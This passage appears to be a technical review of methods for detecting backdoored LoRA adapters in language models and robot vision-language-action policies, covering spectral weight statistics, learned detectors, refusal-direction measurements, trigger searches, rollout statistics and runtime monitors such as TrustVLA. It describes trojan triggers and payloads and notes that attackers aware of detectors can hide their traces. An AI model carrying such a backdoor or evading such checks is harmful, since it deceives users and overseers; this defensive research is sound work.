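*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that never runs the model, so the examiner does not have to guess the trigger. The detector uses the adapter's changes to attention, which lets each token in a language model draw on information from other tokens. An attention layer has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on the others, the value matrix determines what information passes between them, and the output matrix feeds the result back into the rest of the network.

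The detector first multiplies B by A to rebuild the correction ΔW for each of the four matrices. It then finds the singular values of each correction. Any matrix is a sum of simple parts, each of which responds to one pattern in the input by adding one pattern to the output. A singular value is the strength of one part. A rank-16 correction has at most 16 singular values above zero, written σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest. The software can compute these values from a 16 by 16 matrix derived from A and B, which takes much less computation than decomposing a matrix with millions of entries.

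Five statistics then summarise each correction. In the formulas, r is the rank and pⱼ is σⱼ divided by the sum of the singular values.

| Statistic | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | Strength of the strongest part |
| Frobenius norm | √(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) | Overall size of the correction |
| Top share | σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ) | How far the strongest part dominates |
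| Entropy | −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + pᵣ ln pᵣ) | How evenly the strength is spread |
| Kurtosis | From the individual entries of ΔW | How far a few extreme entries stand out from the rest |

Two invented corrections of rank 4 show the difference between an even spread and a concentrated one:

| Singular values | Frobenius norm | Top share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 5.48 | 0.40 | 1.28 |
| 9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 9.02 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

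Both sets of singular values add up to 10. In the first, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 1.28. Four equal values would give the maximum of ln 4, or 1.39. In the second, one value makes up nearly all of the total, so the entropy is much lower.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expected trojaned adapters to resemble the second row more than benign ones do. They reasoned that a trojan is often a simple rule, such as writing a certain word whenever a certain phrase appears, and that a simple rule needs few parts.

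Doubling every entry of a correction doubles its largest singular value and its Frobenius norm but leaves the top share, entropy and kurtosis unchanged. Because uploaders choose different values of α, an examiner has to include the factor α/r when comparing the first two measures across adapters but can ignore it for the other three.

Five statistics for each of four matrices make 20 numbers. The detector converts each one to a standard score, z, by subtracting its average over a set of calibration adapters and dividing by its standard deviation. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, then combines them:

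$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 z_1 + \dots + w_{20} z_{20} + b)}}$$

The weights w and the constant b come from calibration adapters known to be honest or trojaned. A score near 1 suggests a trojan. If the two groups' scores do not overlap on a separate set of validation adapters, the alarm threshold is a quarter of the way from the highest honest score to the lowest trojaned score.

### What 100% accuracy leaves open

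Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested the detector on models with 2 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each family, they trained 400 honest and 100 trojaned adapters for calibration, then 50 more of each for testing. The honest calibration adapters came from eight datasets that included mathematics, coding and question answering. The detector classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

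Even with no false alarms on 50 clean test adapters per family, the true false-alarm rate could be well above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in 50 tries is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is 5.8%. A rate of 5.8% is therefore still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level, and it would produce about 5,800 false alarms in 100,000 clean adapters. If 20 trojaned adapters were mixed in with these and the detector caught all 20, only about one in 290 flagged adapters would contain a trojan. The same arithmetic applies to misses, because each family also had only 50 trojaned test adapters.

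Pooling the three families gives 150 clean adapters with no false alarms, which lowers the upper limit on the false-alarm rate to 2%. But each family had its own detector and threshold, so this limit applies to the detectors' average rate, not to each detector's rate.

These limits also depend on hub adapters resembling the test adapters. The benign test adapters all came from four of the eight calibration datasets and had rank 16, and each apparently changed only the attention matrices of the 21st layer. Public adapters vary far more in rank, training method and the parts of the network they change.

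*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a different weight-based detector, which did raise false alarms when tested on real uploads. It checks full language-model checkpoints, using the sizes of neurons' weights in one of the last layers. Its developers used public checkpoints as the clean examples and edited checkpoints as the trojaned ones. On the 66 checkpoints held back for testing, the detector caught 91.43% of the edited ones and wrongly flagged 9.68% of the clean ones, which is consistent with 32 of 35 and 3 of 31. With so few clean checkpoints, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 2% to 26%.

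### Size or shape

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had found the size of the corrections to be the weakest kind of evidence. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, May 2026) reported nearly the opposite. Size separated clean adapters from trojaned ones perfectly, while several measures of concentration did little better than guessing.

Lelle's adapters modified Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) to detect prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a language model with hidden instructions. The trojaned adapters labeled an attack as harmless when the trigger was present. Each adapter changed 196 matrices, seven in each of 28 layers. Lelle measured the size of each change, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and calculated how much the sizes varied within each adapter. This variation was between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) for the four clean adapters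 and between 1.062 and 1.119 for the 30 trojaned ones.

The highest honest score and the lowest trojaned score differ by less than 1%, so the result depends on how well four adapters represent honest training. The detector raised no false alarms on those four, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 53%. Lelle also set the threshold using the same adapters that the detector then classified.

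The next table compares the two collections. It gives each statistic's AUC when used alone, where 0.5 is guessing.

| | Spectral detector's adapters | Prompt-injection adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Honest adapters | 450 per model family | 4 |
| Honest training data | Eight datasets | One dataset |
| Parts changed | Attention in one layer | Attention and feed-forward parts in 28 layers |
| AUC of size measures | 0.57–0.65 | 0.89–1.00 |
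| AUC of top share and similar measures | 0.75–0.83 | 0.52–0.64 |
| AUC of entropy | 0.75–0.82 | 0.81–0.92 |

The training data probably explains much of the disagreement about size. Adapters for mathematics and coding may differ in size for ordinary reasons, and those differences could easily hide a shift of a few percent from a trojan. All of Lelle's adapters learned the same task from the same 546 examples, so a small shift was visible. Adapters on a hub are varied, like those in the first collection, so size is a poor way to screen unfamiliar uploads.

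The disagreement about shape is smaller than it looks, because both collections give some support to the idea that trojaned corrections are less evenly spread. Lelle concludes from the evidence that a trojan is not a concentrated change, but entropy measures concentration, and it was lower in the trojaned adapters. Averaged over the feed-forward parts, which process each token separately after attention, entropy had an AUC of 0.917.

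No single statistic worked best everywhere in either study. In the three-family study, the best one was top share for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma. When Lelle repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, the measure that had been perfect on Qwen fell to 0.556, and the average size of the corrections separated the two groups perfectly instead. That test had only three honest and three trojaned adapters. All three trojaned values would exceed all three honest ones by chance once in 20 tries, and Lelle was comparing 19 statistics, so a perfect score is weak evidence.

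### Worse results on a larger model

Lelle's most discouraging result for robot policies comes from Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the same size as the language model in OpenVLA. On four honest and 19 trojaned adapters, the original measure's AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.645. The best statistic reached an AUC of 0.697 and caught nine of the trojaned adapters at a threshold that raised no false alarms.

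Each training run starts from random numbers, and on the larger model the choice of those numbers changed the size measure more than the trojan did. Lelle estimates that the trojan's effect fell from about four times the normal variation among honest adapters to about a quarter of it. Measuring additional honest adapters would give a better estimate of that variation but would not reduce it.

A threshold set on rank-16 adapters did not work at other ranks, missing all three trojaned adapters at rank 8 and flagging all three honest ones at rank 32. The measure still separated trojaned from honest adapters within each rank, so an examiner can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and use a threshold for that rank. Setting these thresholds requires a set of honest adapters for every combination of base model and rank.

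Lelle also tested the adapters by running them on a set of prompts, and that method carried over to the other models much better than the weight statistics did.

### A detector trained on thousands of adapters

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of 13,300 clean and trojaned adapters and a detector that learns to distinguish the two groups. The detector is a neural network that takes as input every number in the rebuilt corrections, rather than summary statistics. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the input is 64 matrices of 4096 by 4096, or more than a billion numbers.

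When the training and test adapters contained the same type of trojan, accuracy was between 98.3% and 100%. It stayed near that level on seven language models, and in one test just 100 training adapters were enough for 97% accuracy. Unlike Lelle's statistics, this detector worked well on models with 7 billion parameters, possibly because it used far more of the information in the weights and had many examples of each trojan to learn from.

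Unfamiliar trojans were much harder to detect. Sun and colleagues trained the detector on one of four attack types and tested it on each of the other three. Accuracy was between 50% and 64.3% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 95.3% in the other. Guessing would give 50%.

The AUCs in those tests were better than the accuracies, at 0.66 to 0.99. A detector can rank most trojaned adapters above most clean ones and still have its threshold in the wrong place for a new kind of trojan. In one combination, the AUC was 0.965 but the accuracy was only 64.3%. An examiner with many adapters could therefore use the scores to decide which to test first, but judging a single adapter requires a reliable threshold, which these experiments did not provide.

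Training on three attack types at once, with some changes to the method, raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%. This is the best evidence that a detector can recognise an unfamiliar trojan. But all four attacks put a trigger in text and made the model give one chosen answer in a classification task. A trojan that makes a robot arm drift off course differs much more from the training examples than the fourth attack did.

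Two of the collection's smaller tests are closer to robot policies. One used adapters for a vision transformer, which processes an image in patches, as OpenVLA's vision encoder does. The trigger was a small white square in the corner of the image, and accuracy was 99.67%. The other used Qwen2-VL, a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, and accuracy was 99.33%. In that test the trigger was a phrase in the question and the payload was a fixed word, so the result does not show whether the method can find a trojan that links an object in the camera image to a movement.

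### Adapters made by a different method

A detector can also fail on adapters made with a method it wasn't trained on. Sun and colleagues trained their detector on ordinary LoRA adapters and tested it on AdaLoRA, a variant that distributes rank unevenly across the network. The accuracy was 50% and the AUC was zero, which means that the detector rated every benign adapter as more suspicious than every trojaned one.

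*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) found the same kind of reversal in a study of 38 adapters for a Llama model, some of which made the model more willing to follow harmful requests without needing a trigger. A classifier based on singular values and related measures perfectly separated honest adapters from those trained on reversed human preferences. But it scored adapters built directly from the model's internal activity, instead of by training, as healthier than any of the harmful adapters in its training data. A low score from the classifier would therefore have been a poor reason to trust them, although a downloader would have rejected them after one try because they stopped the model from producing coherent text.

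Differences in how clean models are trained can also cause false alarms. The method for full fine-tunes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) wrongly flagged two of six clean models whose training recipe differed from the reference models'. After every model's weight changes were rescaled to a common size, the method raised neither false alarm and missed no trojans. An examiner comparing adapters from several uploaders could try the same correction.

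Another advantage of Khilar's method is that it needs no trojaned examples. It compares a suspect fine-tune with its base and a few clean fine-tunes, then ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the weight changes respond to it. For all 14 ordinary trojans on two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. A tester could try phrases containing that token. This might help find trigger words for a robot policy, but not triggers such as a red mug or an unusual starting pose, because they don't correspond to a token.

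Most of these results assume an attacker who is not trying to avoid detection. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues list this as a limitation of their work. Khilar found that an attacker who knows what the detector measures can hide the trace without weakening the trojan. An uploader who has read the published papers may therefore pass a weight test that catches less careful attackers.

### Measuring changes in refusal

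In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a different kind of evidence, which requires running the model. They record its internal activity at each layer as it processes harmful requests, which it should refuse, and harmless ones, which it should answer. They then subtract the harmless average from the harmful average to get the model's refusal direction. They calculate this direction for the base model with and without the adapter and measure the angle between the two.

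In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a benign mathematics adapter changed the direction moderately, while five trojaned adapters changed it much more. The comparison includes only one benign adapter, so it doesn't establish how much benign adapters normally change the direction. A benign adapter that teaches a model to write violent fiction might also change it a lot.

LoRA-Patch uses this measurement mainly to weaken trojans. It pushes the activations in the last eight layers back towards the base model's refusal direction while the model runs. Depending on the model, this reduced the triggers' average success rate across five attacks from 74–78% to 39–50%. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. A patch took less than 20 seconds to build.

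The trojans in these experiments made a chat model comply with harmful requests, which would explain why they disturbed its refusal direction. A robot policy may have no refusal behaviour to disturb. OpenVLA outputs an arm command for any instruction, and its training demonstrations show robots doing tasks, not declining them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, found more generally that a defence's effectiveness depends on both the model's architecture and its safety training. An equivalent test for robot policies would need some other internal change that trojans cause and honest fine-tuning does not, and nobody appears to have identified one.

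### What an attention-only test would miss in a robot adapter

As with full checkpoints, no published study appears to have tested a weight-based detector on VLA adapters. The closest work, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), concerns vision-language models. It breaks adapter corrections into their singular components and isolates the directions that serve only the trojan in order to remove them.

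An adapter's feed-forward weights may be a better place to look for a trojan than its attention weights. In their 2024 study of text adapters, Liu and colleagues removed one part at a time from an adapter that inserted a brand name into 92.5% of the relevant answers. Removing the feed-forward part cut the rate to 35%, while removing any one of the four attention matrices left it at 75% or more. Lelle ran a trojaned adapter while substituting activity recorded from a clean one, four layers at a time. Substituting the output of the feed-forward parts cut the trigger's success rate from 73.3% to as little as 3.3%, whereas substituting attention values never brought it below 46.7%.

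The adapters in the test with the 100% result had no feed-forward matrices, so their trojans had to be in the attention matrices. The test therefore doesn't show how well attention statistics detect a trojan that could be elsewhere. An examiner can calculate the same five statistics for feed-forward matrices, but would need new calibration adapters to interpret them.

A trojan in a robot policy can also be outside the language model. BadVLA's is in the part of the policy that processes images, and Dabholkar and colleagues found traces of their edited trojans in the projector and in the filters that first process the image patches. A detector built for the language model's attention matrices would not examine any of these weights.

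Some robot fine-tunes also include parts that are not low-rank corrections. A fine-tune of OpenVLA-OFT, for example, must include an action head as well as any adapter. The original OpenVLA has no equivalent head, so the examiner can only compare it with heads others have trained for the same arm. If the uploader trained the vision encoder without LoRA, the download must also include the changed encoder.

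The first step in inspecting any robot adapter is to account for every array listed in its safetensors header. Arrays that form an A and B pair belong to the adapter, and the examiner can compute their singular values, but a clean result for these pairs does not cover the other arrays. Each of those is either a replacement for part of the base model, which the examiner can compare with the original, or something new.

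When an examiner recovers a merged adapter by subtracting the base model's weights, rounding adds many tiny singular values. The examiner should therefore calculate the top share and entropy from only the largest singular values, up to the adapter's declared rank.

The payload may also affect how visible the trojan is. DropVLA's payload, opening the gripper, is about as simple as making a text model write one fixed word, while BackdoorVLA's is a longer and more complicated sequence of movements. If simple rules leave concentrated corrections, DropVLA's trojan should be easier to find than BackdoorVLA's. This is a guess based on results from text models, and nobody seems to have tested it.

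Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could sometimes read the payload from the weights. In heavily poisoned adapters, the strongest part of one correction pointed towards words related to "hack", but in lightly poisoned ones it rarely did. OpenVLA also represents actions as tokens, so a similar search might reveal a correction that favours one extreme movement. The search would not work for π0, which has no action tokens.

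### An experiment that would settle the question

To test whether these methods work on robots, a laboratory could choose one widely used base model, such as OpenVLA, and collect clean adapters for many tasks, robot arms, ranks and training recipes. It would also need trojaned adapters with a range of published payloads, from task failure to a task the attacker chooses, and with triggers in the image, the instruction and the robot's starting pose. For each trojaned adapter, the laboratory should check in simulation that the trigger works and that, without the trigger, the adapter succeeds about as often as a clean one. Otherwise the detector might learn to recognise poor training instead of trojans.

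The test set should contain types of trojan and training recipes that are absent from the calibration set, because the accuracy of Sun and colleagues' method collapsed when these changed. It should also include merged adapters, whose benign weights may dilute the trojan's trace, and adapters from an attacker who knows how the detector works. Comparing results for the attention layers, feed-forward layers, vision encoder and action head separately would show which weights an examiner needs to read.

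The number of honest test adapters matters most for estimating the false-alarm rate. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 honest adapters with no false alarms. Some of them should be real hub uploads by people unconnected to the study. Those uploads may not be clean, so the researchers would have to investigate each one the detector flagged.

A study might use 400 clean and 100 trojaned adapters for calibration, and 300 clean and 100 trojaned ones for testing. OpenVLA's developers needed 10 to 15 hours per adapter, so these 900 would take between 9,000 and 13,500 hours of processor time before any simulated rollouts. SmolVLA would need much less compute, but Lelle's results were worse at 7 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, so a success on SmolVLA might not carry over to OpenVLA.

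## Testing a policy before deployment

With enough rollouts, a tester can determine whether a downloaded policy works as well as advertised. Determining whether some trigger makes it misbehave is much harder because the tester does not know what the trigger is.

### How many rollouts a fair comparison takes

Suppose a page claims that a new fine-tune completes 95% of its tasks, while an older policy completes 90%. The number of rollouts needed for each policy is roughly

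$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 95% and 90%, n is 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 432. Larger differences need far fewer rollouts:

| True success rates | Rollouts per policy |
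|---|---|
| 95% and 90% | 432 |
| 95% and 85% | 138 |
| 95% and 75% | 47 |
| 95% and 50% | 12 |

Running 432 rollouts of each of the two policies would take 29 hours at two minutes per rollout, including the time to reset the scene. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that robotics researchers usually run 10 to 60 trials per setting. A downloader who runs 20 trials learns little about whether a claimed 95% success rate is accurate. A policy with a true success rate of 95% will succeed in 17 or fewer of 20 trials about 7.5% of the time. Even 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of 86%.

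### Getting more from each rollout

The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) is a good model for comparing policies fairly. Evaluators did not know which policy was running, and the policies ran in random order. To give every policy the same starting scene, evaluators laid a picture of the desired scene over the live camera image and moved the objects until the two matched. Each policy had 50 real or 200 simulated rollouts per task and condition.

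Even 200 rollouts were often too few to show which policy was better. On 16 simulated tasks, the Toyota researchers compared a fine-tuned general-purpose policy with policies trained from scratch on one task each. The fine-tuned policy was clearly better on three tasks and clearly worse on one, and the other 12 comparisons were inconclusive. Scoring errors add to the uncertainty. Other staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts and disagreed with the original success verdict in 2.3% of those they rechecked, which is almost half the difference between a 90% and a 95% success rate.

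Adding trials after an inconclusive result and running the same statistical test again raises the chance of a false finding above 5%, because a difference can arise by luck each time the data are tested. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues designed a test called STEP that accounts for repeated checks, so the tester can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier tests of this kind.

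STEP counts only successes and failures. A later method, N-SCORE, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduced, also uses partial credit. The evidence starts at 1. After each pair of rollouts, the tester multiplies it by

$$1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

where r₁ and r₀ are the two policies' progress scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method sets from earlier results. When the evidence reaches 20, which is 1/0.05, the tester can stop and conclude that the first policy is better. With ξ at 0.5 and a steady lead of 0.4, each pair multiplies the evidence by 1.2, so it passes 20 after 17 pairs.

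The researchers reanalysed the Toyota data on five real tasks with up to 50 rollouts per policy. STEP settled the comparison between policies on two tasks, while N-SCORE with partial credit settled it on four. Partial credit is also useful in a search for trojans, because it distinguishes an arm that picks up a cup and then drops it from one that never reaches the cup.

### Evaluations by other people

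Outside evaluations can supply more rollouts than one downloader could run. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities chose their own tasks and scenes, ran two unidentified policies one after the other on each task, and recorded which was better. The 612 comparisons ranked seven policies more accurately than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 rollouts per policy. The researchers judged accuracy against a reference ranking based on 4,284 rollouts, in which evaluators ran all seven policies on every task.

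The variety of scenes in RoboArena matters more for detecting trojans than its ranking does, because dozens of rooms and hundreds of instructions might include a trigger by chance. But submitters run their policies on their own servers and send only the commands to the evaluators' robots. A good ranking therefore applies to the policy that ran on the server, which may not be the checkpoint on the hub.

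*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) evaluates six released robot models, including π0.5, on capability, robustness, sensitivity to language, and ease of reproduction. Two of the six were still awaiting verification. A fine-tune from an unknown account is unlikely to be tested this thoroughly, so whoever downloads it will probably have to test it themselves. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) offers a cheap real-robot setup for such tests, and its developers got consistent results from independently built setups. It covers only tabletop tasks on one type of low-cost arm.

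### The chance of trying the right trigger

Even if these tests confirm that the new fine-tune is better, it could still contain a trojan. If the trigger is a red mug and no test scene contains one, a trojaned policy can behave exactly like a clean one in all 432 rollouts. More rollouts of the same kind would measure the clean success rate more precisely but would not make the trojan any easier to find.

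The tester therefore has to try things that might be triggers. Say there are 10,000 candidate objects and phrases, only one of which works, and the tester tries 100. The chance of including the right one is 100/10,000, or 1%. If m of the N candidates work and the tester tries k of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^k$$

The chance rises to about 10% with 10 working candidates and to 63% with 100. This chance therefore depends heavily on how closely an input must match the original trigger.

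Testing combinations makes the search larger, since a hundred objects and a hundred phrases make 10,000 pairs, and adding ten starting poses makes 100,000 combinations. Testing objects and phrases separately could have found the BackdoorVLA trojan of Li and colleagues, because either part of its trigger often worked alone. It would miss a trojan that needs both parts. The trigger's position can also matter, because DropVLA's red mark had almost no effect at the centre of the image.

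An unreliable trojan takes longer to find. If the trigger object makes the robot drop something in only 20% of rollouts, as in the real-arm tests of DropVLA, the tester needs 14 rollouts with that object for a 95% chance of seeing a drop. A budget of 100 rollouts would then cover only seven objects.

### Testing inputs related to the trigger

Lelle's study of text adapters is the best evidence that a tester can find a trojan without guessing its exact trigger. The trigger was a citation of one RFC, a document in the numbered series that defines internet standards. A heavily poisoned adapter also responded to 96% of citations of other RFCs, but to only 17% of similar citations of other technical authorities.

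Testers cannot easily predict which related inputs will activate a backdoor. A Llama model trained on the same poisoned data responded to phrases beginning with "per", the first word of the trigger, and even to a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory". A tester who assumed that it had learned to recognise RFCs, as the first model had, would have been wrong.

Lelle turned this into a test that put each of 21 phrases in front of known prompt injections and measured how often the adapter called them harmless. Lelle calculated the average rate over all phrases and the gap between the highest rate and that average. For one strongly trojaned adapter, the highest rate was 1.00 and the average 0.30, a gap of 0.70. A clean adapter had a gap of 0.02.

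The full set of phrases identified all 30 trojaned adapters and raised no false alarms on four clean ones. It did equally well without the exact trigger if the five other RFC citations remained. With no RFC citations, it found 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the statistic. The missed adapters all had weaker trojans that responded less reliably to their own trigger.

The test worked less well on a second trigger, a sentence claiming an administrator's authority. The trojan responded to close variants of that sentence and almost nothing else. Without those variants in the test, the gap was 0.029 for a clean adapter and 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031 for three trojaned ones, so it didn't distinguish them. The average rate did slightly better, flagging two of the three trojaned adapters and putting the third right at the threshold. Testing varied phrases is therefore worthwhile, but a negative result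 can't rule out a narrow trigger.

### Adapting the test to a robot

A text model can answer thousands of prompts in the time a robot arm takes to stack a few cups. Testing 10,000 objects as possible triggers, at one minute each, would take almost 167 hours, so a tester needs ways to check more of them per rollout.

A tester can put several objects in the scene at once. A hundred rollouts with 20 new objects each would cover 2,000 of the 10,000 candidates, raising the chance of including a single working trigger from 1% to 20%. If the policy fails, the tester can remove half the objects and try again. But one object may hide another from the camera, and a crowded table may make even a clean policy fail.

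A tester can also check single commands instead of complete rollouts. The tester edits a candidate object into a recorded camera image and compares the policy's command with its command for the original image. At OpenVLA's speed of six commands a second, testing 10,000 edits of one image would take 28 minutes. Repeating them on 20 images from different stages of the task would take a little over nine hours, but could find a trojan like DropVLA that acts only after the arm has lifted something.

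The single-command check is inferred from how published trojans behave, and its detection rate is unknown. It would work better on sudden payloads, such as an opening gripper, than on the gradual errors in *BadVLA*.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A tester can use software to search for a trigger instead of guessing. For each class in an image classifier, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change that makes the model put every image in that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, that change may be close to the trigger.

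Lelle tried a simplified version on text adapters. The search started with 64 random phrases and altered the best ones word by word to see which changes made the adapter more likely to call an attack harmless. The search scores perfectly separated three trojaned adapters from three clean ones, but six adapters are weak evidence, and Lelle has not yet reported results for the others.

The search works because the classifier has a short list of possible answers. Lelle's adapters had two, and only one would help an attacker. OpenVLA chooses one of 256 bins for each of seven numbers, which allows 256⁷, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, different commands, and π0 has no list of commands. A tester would have to search without knowing which movement the attacker wanted, and an untargeted trojan such as BadVLA has no fixed bad movement to find.

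Searching for triggers is also harder for a policy than for a classifier, which gives its answer in one step. Each of the policy's commands changes what the camera sees next, which affects the following command. To find out whether a small change eventually makes the arm miss the cup, the search may need to simulate hundreds of steps for every candidate trigger.

Searching for anything that makes the robot fail would also find weaknesses in clean policies. Li and colleagues tested image patches designed to disrupt clean policies, and one type made OpenVLA fail every task in all four LIBERO suites. Finding a pattern that breaks a downloaded policy therefore doesn't prove that somebody planted a trojan. The tester should try the same pattern on a trusted policy trained from the same base, although even a difference between the two could have a cause other than a trojan.

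### Compressing or blurring the trigger away

Another idea is to degrade the camera image enough to destroy the trigger but leave the task visible. *BadVLA* tested this with JPEG compression and random noise. The table gives averages over four LIBERO suites.

| Camera image | Clean success rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 95.8% | 98.8% |
| Strongest compression | 95.2% | 97.7% |
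| Strongest noise | 91.3% | 94.1% |

The attack success rates are slightly lower because the paper's formula lowers the score when clean success falls. With the strongest noise, clean success on the suite of longer tasks was 90.0%, compared with 95.0% for the untrojaned policy. If the trigger still made every attempt fail, the attack success rate would be 90.0/95.0, or 94.7%, which matches the reported figure. The same calculation fits the other suites at the two strongest noise settings. The noise therefore made the robot worse at its tasks and apparently had no effect on the trojan.

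Without compression or noise, the clean success rates match those from the tests that used a block of pixels as the trigger, so these tests may have used one too. If they did, a mug used as the trigger would probably survive compression at least as well, since a person can still recognise a mug in a heavily compressed photograph.

### A practical order

Simulation should come first because failures there do no damage. The tester can run the policy overnight with many objects, instructions and starting poses, and check the claimed success rate at the same time. Some trojans, such as DropVLA, are easier to find in simulation, but others, such as State Backdoor, work better on hardware, so the tester should also run the policy on the real arm even if simulation finds nothing.

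The next tests should use a slow robot with a person ready to stop it. Similarly, before Atreya and colleagues admit a new policy to RoboArena and send it to other laboratories, a trained evaluator runs it on a few tasks and scenes, ready to intervene. The speed limit should be set in the robot's controller, where the policy cannot change it. The objects should be harmless to drop, so an empty plastic kettle is better than a full one. Slowing the arm changes how far it moves between camera images, so the tester should repeat some rollouts at working speed before anyone relies on the results.

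These tests should use objects from the site, including warning labels and anything that stays in view all day. They should use the instructions people there give, in their own words. The arm should start from its usual home position and from the poses it is likely to be in after maintenance or a power cut. If the site has 150 movable objects, testing each one twice would take 300 rollouts, which is fewer than it would take to carefully compare a 95% success rate with a 90% one.

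This protects mainly against triggers already at the site. It does little to stop an attacker who can bring in an unusual object, because that object will not be on the tester's list.

The tester should run the base model alongside the download, with the same objects in the same places. If the base model can't do the task, a fine-tune that the owner or a trusted laboratory has trained makes a better comparison. The tester should compare how much each policy's performance changes when a possible trigger object appears, since even a clean policy may do slightly worse with an unfamiliar mug in view, as in *BadVLA*'s tests.

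A suspicious failure needs a fresh test, since some failures will coincide with a new object by chance. The tester could run ten more rollouts, five with the object and five without, in random order. If the policy fails all five with the object and none without it, the chance of that pattern arising by luck is 1 in 252. A policy that fails half its ordinary attempts needs more rollouts, because it will probably fail some without the object even if the trigger works every time.

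A policy can behave strangely in particular scenes without having been trojaned. In the Toyota study, one fine-tuned policy never left its starting pose in 89 of 200 simulated rollouts of a task that required turning over a cup. When the researchers changed the test conditions, it no longer froze. A tester who saw this in a stranger's upload would reasonably suspect a trojan, but the researchers had trained this policy themselves. Either kind of fault makes a policy unfit to deploy, so the owner can reject it without knowing whether anyone intended the failure.

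All of these tests should use the exact configuration that will control the robot, because an adapter can behave differently once the model is quantised (stored with less precise numbers). Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed this for language models in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*. The tester should also record the versions of the weights and normalisation statistics used, and repeat the site tests if either changes.

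## Detecting and removing a trojan in operation

A monitor that runs alongside the policy doesn't have to guess the trigger, as a tester does before deployment. If the trigger appears during normal work, the monitor only needs to detect the change that the trigger causes inside the network. People who download a policy can attempt this because they can read every number the network computes. TrustVLA and TMT, two monitors built for VLA models, check for different kinds of change.

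### TrustVLA

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, describe a monitor that looks for a small region of the camera image whose removal returns the policy's internal uncertainty to normal. OpenVLA divides the image into 256 patches. At each layer, TrustVLA takes the numbers for each patch and passes them through the part of the network that normally chooses the next token. This gives one score for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. The patch's total evidence, E, is the sum of the exponentials of those scores, and its uncertainty is

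$$U = \frac{V}{E + 2V}$$

In an ordinary scene, uncertainty varies from patch to patch. Fu and colleagues argue that a trigger can raise the evidence for many patches at once, which makes their uncertainties low and nearly equal. For example, if two patches have evidence of V and 2V, their uncertainties are 1/3 and 1/4, a gap of 0.083. If a trigger multiplies the evidence for each by ten, the uncertainties fall to 1/12 and 1/22, and the gap shrinks to 0.038. TrustVLA combines measures of this effect with a measure of unusual variation in the earliest layer. It flags the image if the total exceeds a threshold set on trigger-free rollouts.

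The monitor then searches for the cause. It lists image patches that receive unusually high attention in the later layers, groups them into regions of at most 16 patches, and temporarily masks each region. If masking a region brings the score back below the threshold, TrustVLA fills that region in from its surroundings and gives the policy the edited image. If no region passes this test, TrustVLA is designed to stop the robot.

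The next table shows task success. The simulated results are ranges over four LIBERO suites.

| Policy and attack | No trigger | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with TrustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, BadVLA | 94.0–98.6% | 0% | 84.0–97.6% |
| OpenVLA, INFUSE | 92.6–98.0% | 0% | 86.6–97.4% |
| π0.5, BadVLA | 79.8–96.0% | 0–0.6% | 60.6–90.8% |
| π0.5, BadVLA, real arm, strawberries | 17 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
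| π0.5, BadVLA, real arm, blocks | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

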